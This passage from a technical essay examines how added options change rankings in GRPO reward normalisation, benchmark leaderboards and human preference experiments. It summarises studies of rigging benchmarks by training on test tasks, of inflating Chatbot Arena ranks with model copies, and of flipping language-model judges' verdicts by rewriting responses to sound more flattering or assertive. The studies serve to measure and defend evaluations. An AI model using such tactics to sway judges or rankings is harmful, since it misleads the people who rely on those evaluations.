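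The division can also cancel the effect of a developer's chosen weights. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes agents that earned a small bonus for making good predictions. When only that bonus varied within a group, GRPO scaled it up to full size. Changing the bonus's weight tenfold made no difference, and training collapsed at every setting. Some developers have dropped the division altogether, as in DeepSeek-V3.2 and a GRPO variant called Dr. GRPO.

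### Choosing what goes into the group

When the only reward is whether an answer is correct, the advantage of a correct answer has a simple form, which *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) derives:

advantage of a correct answer = √(number of wrong answers ÷ number of correct answers)

In a group of eight with two correct answers, each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73. If six are correct, each gets 0.58, so the same answer can get three times the advantage in one group as in another. This may be useful, since a rare success is probably more informative than a common one. But the number of correct answers also depends on chance, particularly in small groups.

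If all the answers in a group are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. One method, DAPO, skips such groups. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) instead considers adding imaginary responses with a reward of zero. With eight correct answers and two imaginary failures, the mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation 0.4, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.5. The model now learns from the group only because of responses it never generated. This does not violate the axiom, because a new worst response is an essential addition.

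Near-copies are a problem here too, because a model often gives much the same answer several times. *SALT* (2026) finds that as groups get larger, the number of effectively independent training signals levels off. *DRA-GRPO* (2025) reduces the reward of responses that closely resemble others in their group. The weighting that Procaccia and colleagues proposed looks similar, but it limits how much a near-copy influences the rewards of other responses, and gives the near-copy almost the same reward as the original. DRA-GRPO lowers the rewards of both. If two different correct answers are tied and the model repeats one of them, the other moves ahead. This is sensible if the goal is to make the model try varied approaches, but it means that adding a copy can change the ranking of the existing responses.

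### Combining several rewards

Developers often want several things at once, such as a correct answer in the right format. The simplest approach is to add up the rewards and apply GRPO to the totals. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) object in *GDPO* that this loses information. Suppose two responses are each scored 0 or 1 on two goals. If the first meets neither goal, GRPO gives the two responses the same advantages whether the second meets one goal, for a total of 1, or both, for a total of 2. Adding up the rewards also lets the one that varies most dominate the total.

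Their method, GDPO, applies the GRPO formula to each reward separately and then adds the results. It also rescales the sums across the prompts in a batch, which does not affect the order of responses to the same prompt. They compared the two methods by training small models to use software tools. Averaged over five runs, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters made correct tool calls 32.8% of the time with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and used the correct format 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. On competition mathematics with a length limit, GDPO usually kept more answers within the limit and was more accurate in most comparisons, though GRPO was slightly more accurate in a few.

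Other researchers soon adopted GDPO. *Decomposer* (2026) uses it to train a model that turns sheet music into programs, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as a setting in TRL, a widely used training library. An earlier method, *MO-GRPO* (2025), also normalises several rewards so that differences in scale don't unbalance them.

Normalising each reward separately has a side effect, which appears if we think of the rewards as judges. Suppose response a has rewards of 1 and 0, and response b has 0 and 1. In a group with only these two, both get a total of 0, so they tie. The model then generates a response c with rewards of 0.5 and 0. On the first reward c lies in the middle, and on the second it ties with a for the lowest, so c is an inessential addition. But a now leads b by 0.52 to 0.19:

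| Response | Rewards | Normalised first reward | Normalised second reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 0 | 1.22 | −0.71 | 0.52 |
| b | 0, 1 | −1.22 | 1.41 | 0.19 |
| c | 0.5, 0 | 0 | −0.71 | −0.71 |

Adding c reduces the standard deviation of the first reward from 0.5 to 0.41, because c's first reward is at the mean. The second reward's standard deviation falls less, from 0.5 to 0.47. A difference of 1 on the first reward therefore counts for more than a difference of 1 on the second, which breaks the tie in favor of a. Adding c can also reverse an order. If the second reward had a weight of 1.05, b would be ahead of a before the model generated c and behind a afterwards.

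One extra response will usually reorder only responses that were already close, and it has less effect in a larger group. But the ranking still depends on the rest of the group. Suppose 15 of 16 responses are within the length limit and 8 of 16 are correct. The standard deviations are 0.24 and 0.5, so after each reward is divided by its standard deviation, meeting the length limit is worth 4.1 and being correct is worth 2. A short wrong answer then ranks above a long correct one, even though the developer gave both goals the same weight. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) extends GDPO with a factor that adjusts each reward's weight according to how close the model is to mastering it.

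### Dividing by the range

The responses a and b stay tied when c is added if GDPO divides each reward by its range (the highest value in the group minus the lowest) instead of its standard deviation. Both rewards have a range of 1 with or without c. After GDPO subtracts each reward's mean, a and b each total 0 without c and 0.17 with it.

Dividing rewards by their range gives the 0–1 normalisation from Sprumont's lemma, apart from a shift that all the responses share, so it satisfies independence of inessential expansions. Dividing by the standard deviation violates the axiom, because the standard deviation depends on every reward in the group, including those in the middle.

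Using ranks instead of scores would not prevent this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also describes GOPO, which scores responses only by their rank within the group, on the grounds that a reward model's numbers mean little beyond their order. With one reward, adding a response never reorders the others. But ranking the responses separately on two rewards and summing the ranks would be a Borda count, and adding c would again put a ahead of b.

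No published training run appears to scale separate rewards by their range, so the drawbacks of doing this are unknown. The closest evidence is a test in which Liu and colleagues removed the standard deviation from ordinary GRPO. The small Qwen model learned to call tools about as well as with ordinary GRPO but never learned the correct format. However, that test added up the rewards without scaling them, and the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 while the format reward ran from 0 to 1. Dividing each reward by its range would have given them more equal weight.

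Range scaling shares the weaknesses of any 0–1 normalisation. One extremely bad response can shrink the differences among all the others, and a trivial gap between 0.50 and 0.51 can count as the full distance from worst to best. When rewards are always 0 or 1, the range is 1 in every group with any variation. Dividing by it then changes nothing, so the method loses any benefit from giving rare successes more weight.

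When a reward has known limits, a developer could avoid most of this by dividing it by its full possible range, which is 6 for the correctness reward and 1 for the format reward. The order of two responses would then never depend on the rest of the group. Adding up the unscaled rewards has the same property, but it makes going from the lowest to the highest correctness reward count six times as much as doing the same for format. A reward model's scores have no natural limits, so the developer would first have to choose fixed reference points, such as the score of a barely acceptable response.

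## What happens to a leaderboard when a model is added

Leaderboard operators also have to choose between scoring each model on a fixed scale and scoring it against the other models on the leaderboard. The judges can be people or tests. A benchmark with several tasks produces one ranking of the models per task, so *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) treats the tasks as voters and the models as candidates.

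### Mean win rate

A model's win rate on a task is the share of rivals it beats, and its mean win rate is the average over all tasks. Suppose five models, A to E, have taken tests in maths, coding and law, and then a sixth model, N, joins.

| Model | Maths | Coding | Law | Mean win rate without N | Mean win rate with N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 80 | 83% | 73% |
| B | 60 | 75 | 85 | 75% | 80% |
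| C | 80 | 60 | 60 | 50% | 47% |
| D | 70 | 50 | 70 | 42% | 40% |
| E | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0% | 0% |
| N | 55 | 72 | 82 | – | 60% |

N is not the best or worst model on any task, so it is an inessential addition, but adding it makes A and B change places. Without N, A wins 10 of its 12 comparisons and B wins 9. N scores below both in maths, which gives each of them another win. In coding and law, N scores in the five-point gap below B and above A, so B gains two wins and A gains none. B now leads by 12 wins to 11.

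When there are no ties, mean win rate gives the same order as the Borda count, so this is the same reversal as in the film example, with tasks as the voters. It isn't obvious that adding N has made the ranking worse. A has the higher average score, 80 against 73, but B beats A on two of the three tasks, with or without N.

HELM, a benchmark suite from Stanford University, adopted mean win rate because its tasks use different metrics, and averaging scores on different scales is hard to justify. Gordienko and colleagues report that HELM Capabilities, a 2025 edition, used the average score instead. Its developers said they switched because mean win rate depends on which models are compared and is sensitive to small differences in score. The table shows both problems.

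One argument for keeping mean win rate is that it is hard to cheat. Gordienko and colleagues asked how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to include in a model's training data to bring that model to first place. Suppose A's developer wants to overtake B after N has joined. Training A on the coding test would lift it past N and B, which gives A two more wins and costs B one. That closes the gap by three, when A was only one win behind. To find the minimum number of tasks for overtaking one rival, the developer ranks the tasks by how much training on each would close the gap, then works down the list until the total covers the deficit. To come first, the developer needs one set of tasks that works against every rival at once. Finding the smallest such set is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case.

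Under pairwise majority, A must match or beat B on two of the three tasks to overtake it. A does so on only one, so it is one task short whether or not N is present. Under mean win rate, A needed no extra tasks to overtake B before N joined, but needed one afterwards.

Gordienko and colleagues then calculated these minimums for real benchmarks. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice tests in 57 subjects, the median model would need training on 44.5 subjects to come first under mean win rate, 29 under pairwise majority and 16 under the average score. On the 24 reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, the figures were 22, 12 and 13. The calculation assumes that training on a task gives a perfect score on that task and changes no other scores, so real cheating would probably take more tasks. Mean win rate is the hardest of the three rules to cheat by training, but it is also the only one under which an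 extra model can change how two others compare. On both benchmarks, one model beat every other by majority, though majorities can form cycles in general.

Some leaderboards rank models by majority counts, as in the Copeland rule, and these rankings do depend on which models are included. Shevchenko, Zholobov and colleagues (2024), in *From Variability to Stability*, ranked 11 recommendation algorithms on 30 datasets using eight aggregation methods. They then added an imitation of one algorithm, with scores within 15% of the original's. This destabilised the rankings based on majority counts and on mean rank, which is equivalent to mean win rate. Adding an algorithm that was best on every dataset left both rankings unchanged.

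Adding an algorithm that wins everywhere doesn't change the order of the others, because it beats them all equally. Adding an exact copy of an existing algorithm can change the order, as in the clone test for Borda. This is nearly the reverse of what independence of inessential expansions requires. Under the axiom, the order may change when the winning algorithm is added, because that addition is essential, but not when the copy is added, because a copy is inessential.

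### Unequal numbers of votes

According to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Chatbot Arena first used Elo ratings and later changed to Bradley–Terry. Bradley–Terry scores rank models in Borda order when every pair has the same number of votes. On Chatbot Arena, some pairs get many more votes than others, so the order of two existing models can depend on how many votes a new model has collected.

Suppose A beats B in 5,200 of 10,000 votes. A new model, N, loses to A in 70% of votes and to B in 80%. A and B face the same opponents equally often, so whichever has more wins gets the higher score.

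- With 1,000 votes on each new pair, A has 5,900 wins and B has 5,600, so A ranks higher.
- With 10,000 votes on each new pair, A has 12,200 wins and B has 12,800, so B ranks higher.

The order changes at 4,000 votes per new pair, even though the voters' preferences stay the same. Only the number of times the site has shown N changes.

Chatbot Arena corrects for this by giving less weight to votes on pairs that it shows often. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, give the formula. The site chooses the scores that maximise

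Σ [ 1 ÷ P(pair) ] × log P(winner beats loser)

where the sum covers all votes and P(pair) is the probability that the site shows that pair. In the example, B would move ahead of A as soon as N joined, however few votes N had.

The correction gives each of N's first votes a large weight, so it also amplifies the random variation in them. With 100 votes on each new pair, the difference between 70% and 80% has a standard error of about six percentage points. To limit the effect on the rankings, the site calculates a confidence interval for each score and shows models as tied when their intervals overlap.

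B overtaking A violates Arrow's condition, since no voter has changed their mind about A and B. The weaker axiom allows it if these are the only three models. N loses 70% of its votes against one model and 80% against the other, so at least half of the voters must rank it below both. For those voters, N is a new worst option.

### When the new votes are right

Votes on a new model can also be good evidence about the old ones. Suppose A has beaten B in 12 of 20 votes, which could easily be luck. The new model, N, then faces each of them in 1,000 votes, and wins 50% against A but only 40% against B. N's results imply that B is better than A by 0.41 in log-odds, and fitting all the votes together puts B ahead by 0.37. This change in the ranking is justified, because 2,000 votes against a common opponent are much more informative than 20 direct ones.

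With 10,000 direct votes between A and B, N's results cannot correct that kind of error, because the direct votes already show that slightly more people prefer A. If N's results imply the opposite, the fitted order is a compromise between the two. Bakshi and colleagues found that direct votes between related models are more decisive than the scores predict, so this conflict is most likely between such models.

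Well-chosen extra votes can make the scores more precise. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) estimates how adding, dropping or reversing any vote would change the scores, without refitting the scoring model each time. Adding the 25 most useful votes to a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes on 64 models reduced the paper's measure of overall uncertainty by about 1%, while adding random votes slightly increased it.

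The same method shows that a few votes can reorder models that are nearly tied. Adding nine well-chosen votes, dropping five or reversing three was enough to change which model came first. On average across seven datasets, making one model overtake another with no overlap between their confidence intervals took about 13 times as many changes as swapping their order. So when two old models swap adjacent places after a launch, the most likely explanation may be that their order was already uncertain.

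### Copies of a model

A dishonest company might add models to a leaderboard to move its own up. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, simulated this with about 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes on 55 models. For each model, they searched for the model whose copies would raise its rank the most, then added up to ten copies with the same results as the original. The largest gain moved a model from 19th place to 4th, and the average best gain was 2.74 places.

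A model gains from an added copy of another model if it beats that copy more reliably than its close rivals do, just as B gained from N. Models with many others just above them were the easiest to move up. The copies only repeat existing votes, so the whole effect comes from the ranking rule and the weight it gives each pair.

Adding ten copies of an average model would add about 36,000 votes to the original 100,000, since each vote involves two models and the average model appears in about 3,600 votes. On a live site, those votes would have to come from visitors. The main text leaderboard has over 5 million votes, and Fleisig and colleagues estimate that the effort needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of votes. They did not try any of this on the live site.

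A company can also gain by copying its own model, because each copy gets its own votes and therefore its own luck, and the company can advertise whichever copy ranks highest. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the better of two copies scores on average 0.56 standard errors above its true value, and the best of ten scores 1.54 above. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) simulates this using the site's largest leaderboards as they stood on 1 January 2026. Some models gained seven or more places with one extra copy, even though the simulation assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is correct, which rules out the fault that the other copies exploit. The gains were larger on leaderboards with 30 or fewer votes per pair, such as the one for coding.

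The Leaderboard Illusion had raised the related concern that some companies privately test several versions of a model before a launch. LMArena, which runs the site, published a response, and Fleisig and colleagues describe the extent of the problem as debated.

The simplest defence is to refuse many similar models at once. Fleisig and colleagues knew of no leaderboard with a protection against copies of other companies' models. They also tried changing the rule so that wins by strong models count for more. They ranked the models by their head-to-head records and multiplied the wins of the model in place r by

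(1 − β) + β ÷ r

With β at 0.75, the largest gain from copies fell from 15 places to 8, but the average best gain rose from 2.74 to 2.81. With β at 1, the average rose to 4.39. The change therefore prevents the most extreme jumps but doesn't reduce the average gain. A new model can also alter the ranking used to set the weights.

### Taking models away

The copies were hypothetical, but models already on the leaderboard may affect one another's ranks too. To test this, Fleisig and colleagues removed one family of models at a time, such as all the Claude models, and fitted the scores again, keeping every vote between the remaining models. Removing the family with the most influence on a given model typically moved that model one to four places relative to the other remaining models. Some models benefited from their own family. For example, one Gemma model ranked two places higher when the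 other Gemma models were included.

Part of this effect comes from having fewer votes. Removing the same number of random votes also moved models, but less than removing the ChatGPT, Llama or Command R families did. Removing the Claude family affected the most models, probably because its strongest member had about 14,000 votes, more than any other model.

A single model can also change the ranks of others. 42% of models ranked at least one place higher when a particular other model was present. For 38%, a single model's presence or absence had a larger effect than random removals of the same size. But each comparison used only five random removals, and with dozens of models to try, some would probably have a larger effect by chance.

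Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model from each of their datasets. In the Chatbot Arena votes, this eliminated 6.2% of the data and changed the ranks of 28 of the 63 remaining models, by up to ten places. In MT-Bench, a much smaller dataset with mostly expert judges, it eliminated 30.3% of the votes but did not change the ranking of the others. The best predictor of a model's influence was how many votes it appeared in, though the correlation was only 0.41.

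These removals show that the ranks of real models depend on which other models are on the leaderboard. They don't show how much of that dependence is a fault, because removing a model also removes evidence about the others. Suppose the only votes we had were the 20 between A and B and those involving N. Removing N would put A back in front, but the ranking would be worse because it would rest on only 20 votes.

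### Voters with different favourites

More votes on pairs cannot fix every problem, because they do not show how many people put each model first. Haghtalab and colleagues give an example with six models, a to f. In a divided population, 60% of voters rank them in alphabetical order and 40% in the reverse order. In a mixed population, voters hold ten different rankings, all with a, b or c first. In both populations, 60% of voters prefer the alphabetically earlier model in every pair, so Bradley–Terry ranks the models a, b, c, d, e, f both times.

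If each voter tries the top three models, everyone in the mixed population finds their favourite, but 40% of people in the divided population find only the three models they like least.

Haghtalab and colleagues propose that a ranking should be locally stable, meaning that for every k, at most 1/k of voters prefer any given model outside the top k to every model in it. The divided population's ranking fails this at k = 3, since 40% of voters prefer f to all of a, b and c.

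To produce a stable ranking, the method has each voter compare several pairs of models instead of one. It picks a few models that suit many voters, sets those voters aside, and picks more models for the voters who remain. One version does this for groups of one, two, four and more models, and ranks the models in the order they first appear.

The proof behind this version is weak for short lists, because it allows the share of dissatisfied voters to reach about 64/k, which excludes nothing until k is above 64. The method did much better in simulations with 20 leading models and artificial voters based on real Chatbot Arena votes in 20 categories of prompt, where the new rankings passed the test every time. The Bradley–Terry ranking failed for the top four and the top five when voters in each category mostly agreed. It failed only for the top five when they agreed less, and passed throughout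 when they varied widely.

The voters had to be artificial because the method chooses each question based on earlier answers, which is impossible with votes that a site has already collected. The method also assumes that each voter has one fixed ranking, but a real person may prefer one model for code and another for poems.

Local stability would limit the effect of adding near-copies. In the divided population, it would require f to be in the top three however many near-copies of a someone added, because 40% of voters would still prefer f to all of them. Bradley–Terry would push f further down with each copy. But local stability doesn't prevent a new model from changing the order of a and b. Haghtalab and colleagues kept the set of models fixed in their simulations, so there is no evidence yet on how often a new model would do this.

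## How to test for menu-dependence and limit it

Testing for menu-dependence requires larger menus than the pairs used in leaderboards. The decoy experiments with beers and documents used larger menus, but they mostly tested essential additions. A small change to the design would make the same decoy inessential.

### An experiment with human annotators

Take a prompt with two good answers, A and B, that people find hard to choose between. Then write D, a copy of A with a mistake in it, and Z, a deliberately poor answer that goes on every menu. Anyone who ranks A above D and D above Z cannot have D as their best or worst response, whichever way they rank A and B. The experiment has six steps:

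1. Find each participant's best and worst response by having them compare the responses two at a time. Keep a prompt for a participant only if they put D below A and above Z. This has to happen before the main test, because the menu in the main test could affect where people rank D.
2. A week or two later, assign menus at random. A computer decides, separately for each participant and prompt, whether to show A, B and Z or A, B, Z and D.
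3. Ask for a complete ranking. If participants named only their favourite, D could take choices from A without anyone changing their mind about A and B.
4. Rotate the positions. It is not enough to keep moving the first response to the end, because this puts A before B in two of the three orders of A, B, Z and in three of the four orders of A, B, Z, D. A habit of favouring earlier responses would then look like an effect of D. Using the mirror image of each order as well puts A before B half the time on both menus.
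5. Show some participants the same menu twice, on different days, to measure how often they reverse A and B when nothing has changed. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) describes a dataset in which each person chose only once from each pair, which makes individual choice probabilities hard to estimate.
6. Calculate the effect within each prompt before combining prompts, since pooling can imitate a menu effect.

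For the last step, suppose that on one prompt p participants prefer A and q prefer B when D is on the menu, while r prefer A and s prefer B when it is not. If n is the total number of participants for that prompt, the combined effect is

odds ratio = Σ (p × s ÷ n) ÷ Σ (q × r ÷ n)

where both sums run over all prompts. This is the Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio, which Bakshi and colleagues used for their language-model judges. A value of 1 means that D had no effect on average.

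Four responses take longer to read than three, so people may rank them more carelessly, which would push the share preferring A to B towards 50%. A third menu of A, B, Z and D′ can rule this out. D′ is a flawed copy of B that the participant ranks below B and above Z. Carelessness should affect both four-response menus about equally. If more people prefer A to B when the menu includes D than when it includes D′, the difference probably comes from which answer the flawed copy resembles.

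### How many rankings the experiment needs

Suppose half the participants prefer A without D, and the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 55% at the 5% significance level. The number of rankings needed for each menu is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45] ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,560

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Three menus need about 4,700 rankings. If participants meet the conditions in step 1 only a third of the time, the researcher has to screen about 14,000 combinations of participant and prompt. A ten-point shift would need only about 385 rankings per menu.

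The calculation assumes that the rankings are independent. Suppose instead that each participant ranked responses to ten prompts, always with the same kind of menu, and that answers from the same participant had a correlation of 0.05. The experiment would then need 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45 times as many rankings. Assigning the menu separately for each prompt avoids most of this increase, because participants then rank both kinds of menu.

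It is cheaper to have each participant rank both menus on different days. Only people who reverse A and B are then informative, and the number of participants needed is about

7.84 × (share who reverse) ÷ (shift)²

If 32% of participants reverse their order of A and B, roughly the rate at which people changed their answers in the three-day repeat, the experiment needs about 1,000 participants and 2,000 rankings. With a five-point shift towards A, about 185 participants would move towards A and 135 towards B. However, people may remember their first ranking and repeat it, which would hide some of the effect.

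### A simpler test with pictures of food

*Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models* (Corrêa, Sankagiri and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with some of these features. It showed 207 people a picture of a food and asked which of three others was most similar to it. Each question had two versions that differed in one option, and each participant saw one version at random. In one question, the options were a kiwi, a raspberry and either a strawberry or a pear. More people chose the kiwi when the third option was the strawberry, and more chose the raspberry when it was the pear.

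The answers violated Luce's choice axiom. If the axiom held, a standard test would give a result this extreme about 15 times in a million, though a more cautious Bayesian check gave a probability of 4%. Corrêa and colleagues had written those questions to produce menu effects, so they ran a second survey with randomly chosen foods, and the axiom failed there too. In both surveys, the variation caused by the menu was about 14% as large as the variation in similarity between foods. This suggests that menu effects also occur outside carefully built examples.

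However, each participant named only one option, so people matching by colour may have chosen the strawberry instead of the raspberry without anyone changing how they ranked the raspberry and the kiwi. To check whether differences between people explained the result, Corrêa and colleagues measured how unusual each participant's answers were. After they removed one of the 148 participants as an outlier, the answers were consistent with a single population.

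This check can detect a few odd participants but not two equal groups that choose differently. If half the participants always match by colour, the other half always match by type of food, and the two rules always give different answers, each answer gets half the choices and nobody looks unusual. Complete rankings would avoid the problem because they show how each person orders the raspberry and the kiwi.

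### Why a general test needs so many observations

Seshadri and Ugander (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*, worked out how many observations any test of Luce's axiom needs if it has to catch every possible kind of violation. Their answer depends on d, the sum of the sizes of all the menus that the test covers. With three responses there are three menus of two and one menu of three, so d is 9. With 20 responses there are over a million menus and d is about 10.5 million. For violations of a given size δ, the number of observations must grow at least as fast as

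√d ÷ δ²

apart from a factor that depends on how the menus overlap. When the test covers every possible menu, this minimum is exponential in the number of responses. It is about 860 times as high for 40 responses as for 20.

This is because people can obey the axiom on nearly every menu and break it on a few. A test that never shows those few menus cannot detect the violation, however much data it has on the others. If the test covers only pairs, the minimum grows only in proportion to the number of responses. These are lower limits, and Seshadri and Ugander do not provide a test that reaches them. Several older tests perform badly in practice. Seshadri and Ugander cite simulations in which one kind of test often rejected the axiom even though the simulated choosers obeyed it, and this persisted with very large datasets.

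The experiment with A, B, D and Z avoids the problem by testing for only one kind of change, in one preference, after one kind of addition. The number of rankings it needs depends on the size of the shift, not on how many responses exist. Luce considered a similarly narrow test, comparing the odds between two options on a menu of two and a menu of three, and estimated that it would take thousands of observations. A negative result from such a narrow test provides little evidence about other additions, because people might ignore a flawed copy of A but react to an unusually long response.

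### Separating the judges from the rule

A researcher can use the same rankings to measure how much of a change comes from the judges and how much from the aggregation rule. The researcher applies the rule separately to the rankings of A, B and Z, to the rankings of all four responses with D deleted, and to those four-response rankings with D included.

Suppose 100 people rank each menu and everybody puts Z last. Without D on the screen, 48 prefer A to B. With D on the screen, 53 do, and 23 of those 53 place D between A and B. Everyone else puts D just above Z. The Borda count gives these totals:

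| Rankings | A | B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who saw A, B and Z | 148 | 152 | −4 |
| People who saw all four, with D deleted | 153 | 147 | 6 |
| People who saw all four, with D included | 253 | 224 | 29 |

The ten-point change between the first two rows comes from people's answers and could easily be chance, since two random groups of 100 will often differ by five people. The 23-point change between the last two rows comes entirely from the rule, because both rows use the same rankings. With pairwise majority instead of Borda, those two rows would give the same result.

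The sampling of comparisons doesn't affect the result here, because a complete ranking contains every pair. A researcher could measure the effect of sampling by drawing pairs from these rankings in different proportions, fitting Bradley–Terry scores to each set, and checking whether A and B change order.

### Changing what the judge sees

If the test finds menu-dependence, the most direct remedy is to score responses one at a time. A language model that reads each response in a new conversation cannot be influenced by the others. People can remember earlier responses, so their scores may instead depend on the order in which they see them.

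Judging responses separately also reduces a different bias. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, four open language models judged pairs of responses, and the researchers then rewrote the rejected response to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing its facts. This reversed about 35% of the verdicts when the judge compared the two responses, but 9% when it scored each one alone from 1 to 7. These figures measure how easily style sways a judge, not menu-dependence, because the researchers changed one response without adding or removing any.

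Another experiment in the same work suggests that when a judge reverses fewer verdicts, the reason is not that its scores are too coarse to react to anything. Two of the larger models judged a response that followed all of a prompt's formatting instructions and an assertive one that broke some. They still ranked the first response higher when they scored each one alone, but did so much less reliably when they compared the two.

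Scoring each response on its own works less well when responses differ only slightly. A judge may give two good answers a 6 each and miss a difference that would be obvious side by side. People also use scales differently, so one person's 5 may be another's 6. Showing the judge exactly two responses avoids this difference in scales and keeps any third response off the screen, but it makes the judge more likely to be swayed by style.

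A different approach is to put the same two reference responses on every menu, one excellent and one terrible. As long as a judge places every other response between them, each new response is inessential and the 0–1 scale stays fixed. This would prevent the reversal under relative utilitarianism in which response W became three annotators' new worst option and put B ahead of A.

Reference responses would only partly stabilise ratings. When the five annotators rated responses by the range–frequency formula, adding M changed their ratings even though each annotator's best and worst responses stayed the same. Annotators would also need time to read the two extra responses, and an excellent one may reveal the answer. On questions about values, annotators are unlikely to all agree on which response is best.

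### Changing how choices become scores

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, propose letting annotators reject every response on the menu. Ordinary Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, and a "reject all" option supplies one:

reward of A = log [ P(choose A) ÷ P(reject all) ]

A positive reward means that annotators choose A more often than they reject everything, which Rho and Lee treat as acceptable.

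Rho and Lee tested this on film reviews, using a sentiment classifier with added random noise in place of human annotators. The usual method, taking the highest-scoring of 32 responses, accepted a bad response for 210 of 1,000 prompts. Another version generated up to two batches of 16 and accepted a response only if its reward was well above zero. It accepted a bad response for 63 prompts. Average quality fell slightly, from 0.486 to 0.466 on a scale from −1 to 1. Some of the reduction in bad responses comes from the stricter threshold, which Rho and Lee set using prompts that were hard for their model.

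Rewards can still depend on the menu under this method, because it assumes Luce's axiom. In the earlier example of detailed and short answers, if 10% of people reject everything, 54% like detail and 36% like short answers. With one answer of each kind, the detailed answer's reward is log(54/10) = 1.69 and the short one's is log(36/10) = 1.28. Adding a second detailed answer splits the 54%, so the reward for each detailed answer falls to log(27/10) = 0.99, below the short one's. Rho and Lee acknowledge that similar responses would call for a richer model. The zero point can also move, as when Chatbot Arena's voters began to call both responses bad more often even though the models had not changed.

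Choice models such as DeepHalo drop Luce's axiom and try to learn the menu's effects. Zhang and colleagues build a response's utility from several parts:

utility of A on a menu = A's own utility + the effect of each other option on A + the effect of each pair of other options on A + …

The model then turns these utilities into choice probabilities with the usual formula. Each layer of this neural network adds one more order of effect, so a researcher can choose the number of layers to limit the model to the effects of single options or of pairs.

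The results come from travel and hotel choices. On shopping trips in San Francisco, a model that obeys Luce's axiom had a log loss of 1.726 on new data (lower is better). A model that adds only the effects of single options reached 1.569, and DeepHalo reached 1.526. Allowing effects beyond pairs of other options barely improved DeepHalo's fit. On a larger set of trips in London, DeepHalo reduced the loss from 0.864 to 0.643. But a flexible model with no menu effects reached 0.683, so most of that improvement probably did not come from modelling menu effects.

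Such a model also cannot separate menu-dependence from fixed differences between people. Zhang and colleagues use an invented drinks market in which Coke and 7-Up each get half the choices. When Pepsi joins, it takes 49%, leaving 1% for Coke and 50% for 7-Up. The model represents this as Pepsi lowering Coke's utility relative to 7-Up's. But the same shares would result if half the customers always wanted a cola and nearly always preferred Pepsi to Coke, and nobody changed their mind about Coke and 7-Up.

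A developer who wanted to remove the menu's effects would also have to decide which menu to treat as neutral. The natural choice is A and B alone, since choices show only how the menu changes one option's utility relative to another's. The model would then estimate what people would choose from a pair, but showing them the pair is simpler. Such models are more useful for data already collected from larger menus. They would need a lot of data, because responses rarely recur across prompts and the model would have to learn from features of the text. The London data contained 81,086 trips, about ten times the number of menus in PRISM.

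Bakshi and colleagues propose a much smaller similarity correction for leaderboards, with four to six extra parameters. It makes the predicted results between related models more one-sided and raises the predicted share of ties. On held-out votes, ordinary Bradley–Terry scores put the log-odds between related models about 9% too close to zero, and the correction roughly halved this error.

The correction reduced overall prediction error by only about 0.1%, and nearly all of that came from predicting ties better. No model moved more than three places in the ranking, because about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models. When Bakshi and colleagues fitted the correction to the 2024 data and applied it unchanged to models from 2025, they could not tell whether it still improved the odds between related models.

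The correction does not address menu-dependence, since Chatbot Arena's voters see only two responses. It might reduce how much a new model shifts the scores of others by fitting related models better, but Bakshi and colleagues tested how well it predicts votes, not the stability of the scores. Clone-robust weighting, range scaling, majority rules and maximal lotteries also change only the rule for aggregating preferences. If a third response has already changed what annotators prefer, all of these methods take the changed preferences as given.

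### Collecting different comparisons

For a company that wants to know whether a new model beats its predecessor, direct votes between the two are more useful than a better formula. Bakshi and colleagues simulated this choice with the model they had fitted to Chatbot Arena. They measured the typical error in the estimated win rate, in percentage points:

| Votes for the new model | Against unrelated models | Directly against its predecessor |
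|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| 300 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 3,000 | 2.7 | 0.9 |

With votes against unrelated models, the error never falls much below 2.5 points, because Bradley–Terry gives inaccurate estimates of how decisively people choose between related models. About 260 direct votes are enough to bring the error within three points. The simulation shows how large the advantage of direct votes would be if the fitted multipliers are correct, but it doesn't test whether they are.

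A leaderboard could also completely prevent new models from changing the order of old ones by fitting the old models' scores only to votes between old models. But this would throw away useful evidence when the old models have few direct votes.

### When a menu effect is worth keeping

Removing menu effects from judgements can also discard evidence. Annotators who scored each answer alone would probably miss the wrong tax rate that a third answer exposed.

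The experiment with D would mostly miss this kind of learning, because every participant reads D in the first step. To measure it, a researcher would need people who had never seen the third answer and prompts with known correct answers, and would then check whether people stay more accurate once the third answer is gone.

When developers split a larger menu into pairs, they can store the whole menu with each pair, including each response's position. This adds no work for annotators, and it would let researchers check later whether the other responses influenced the choice, so developers don't have to decide in advance which effects to keep. Bakshi and colleagues could look for menu effects in PRISM only because the dataset records which responses each participant saw together.
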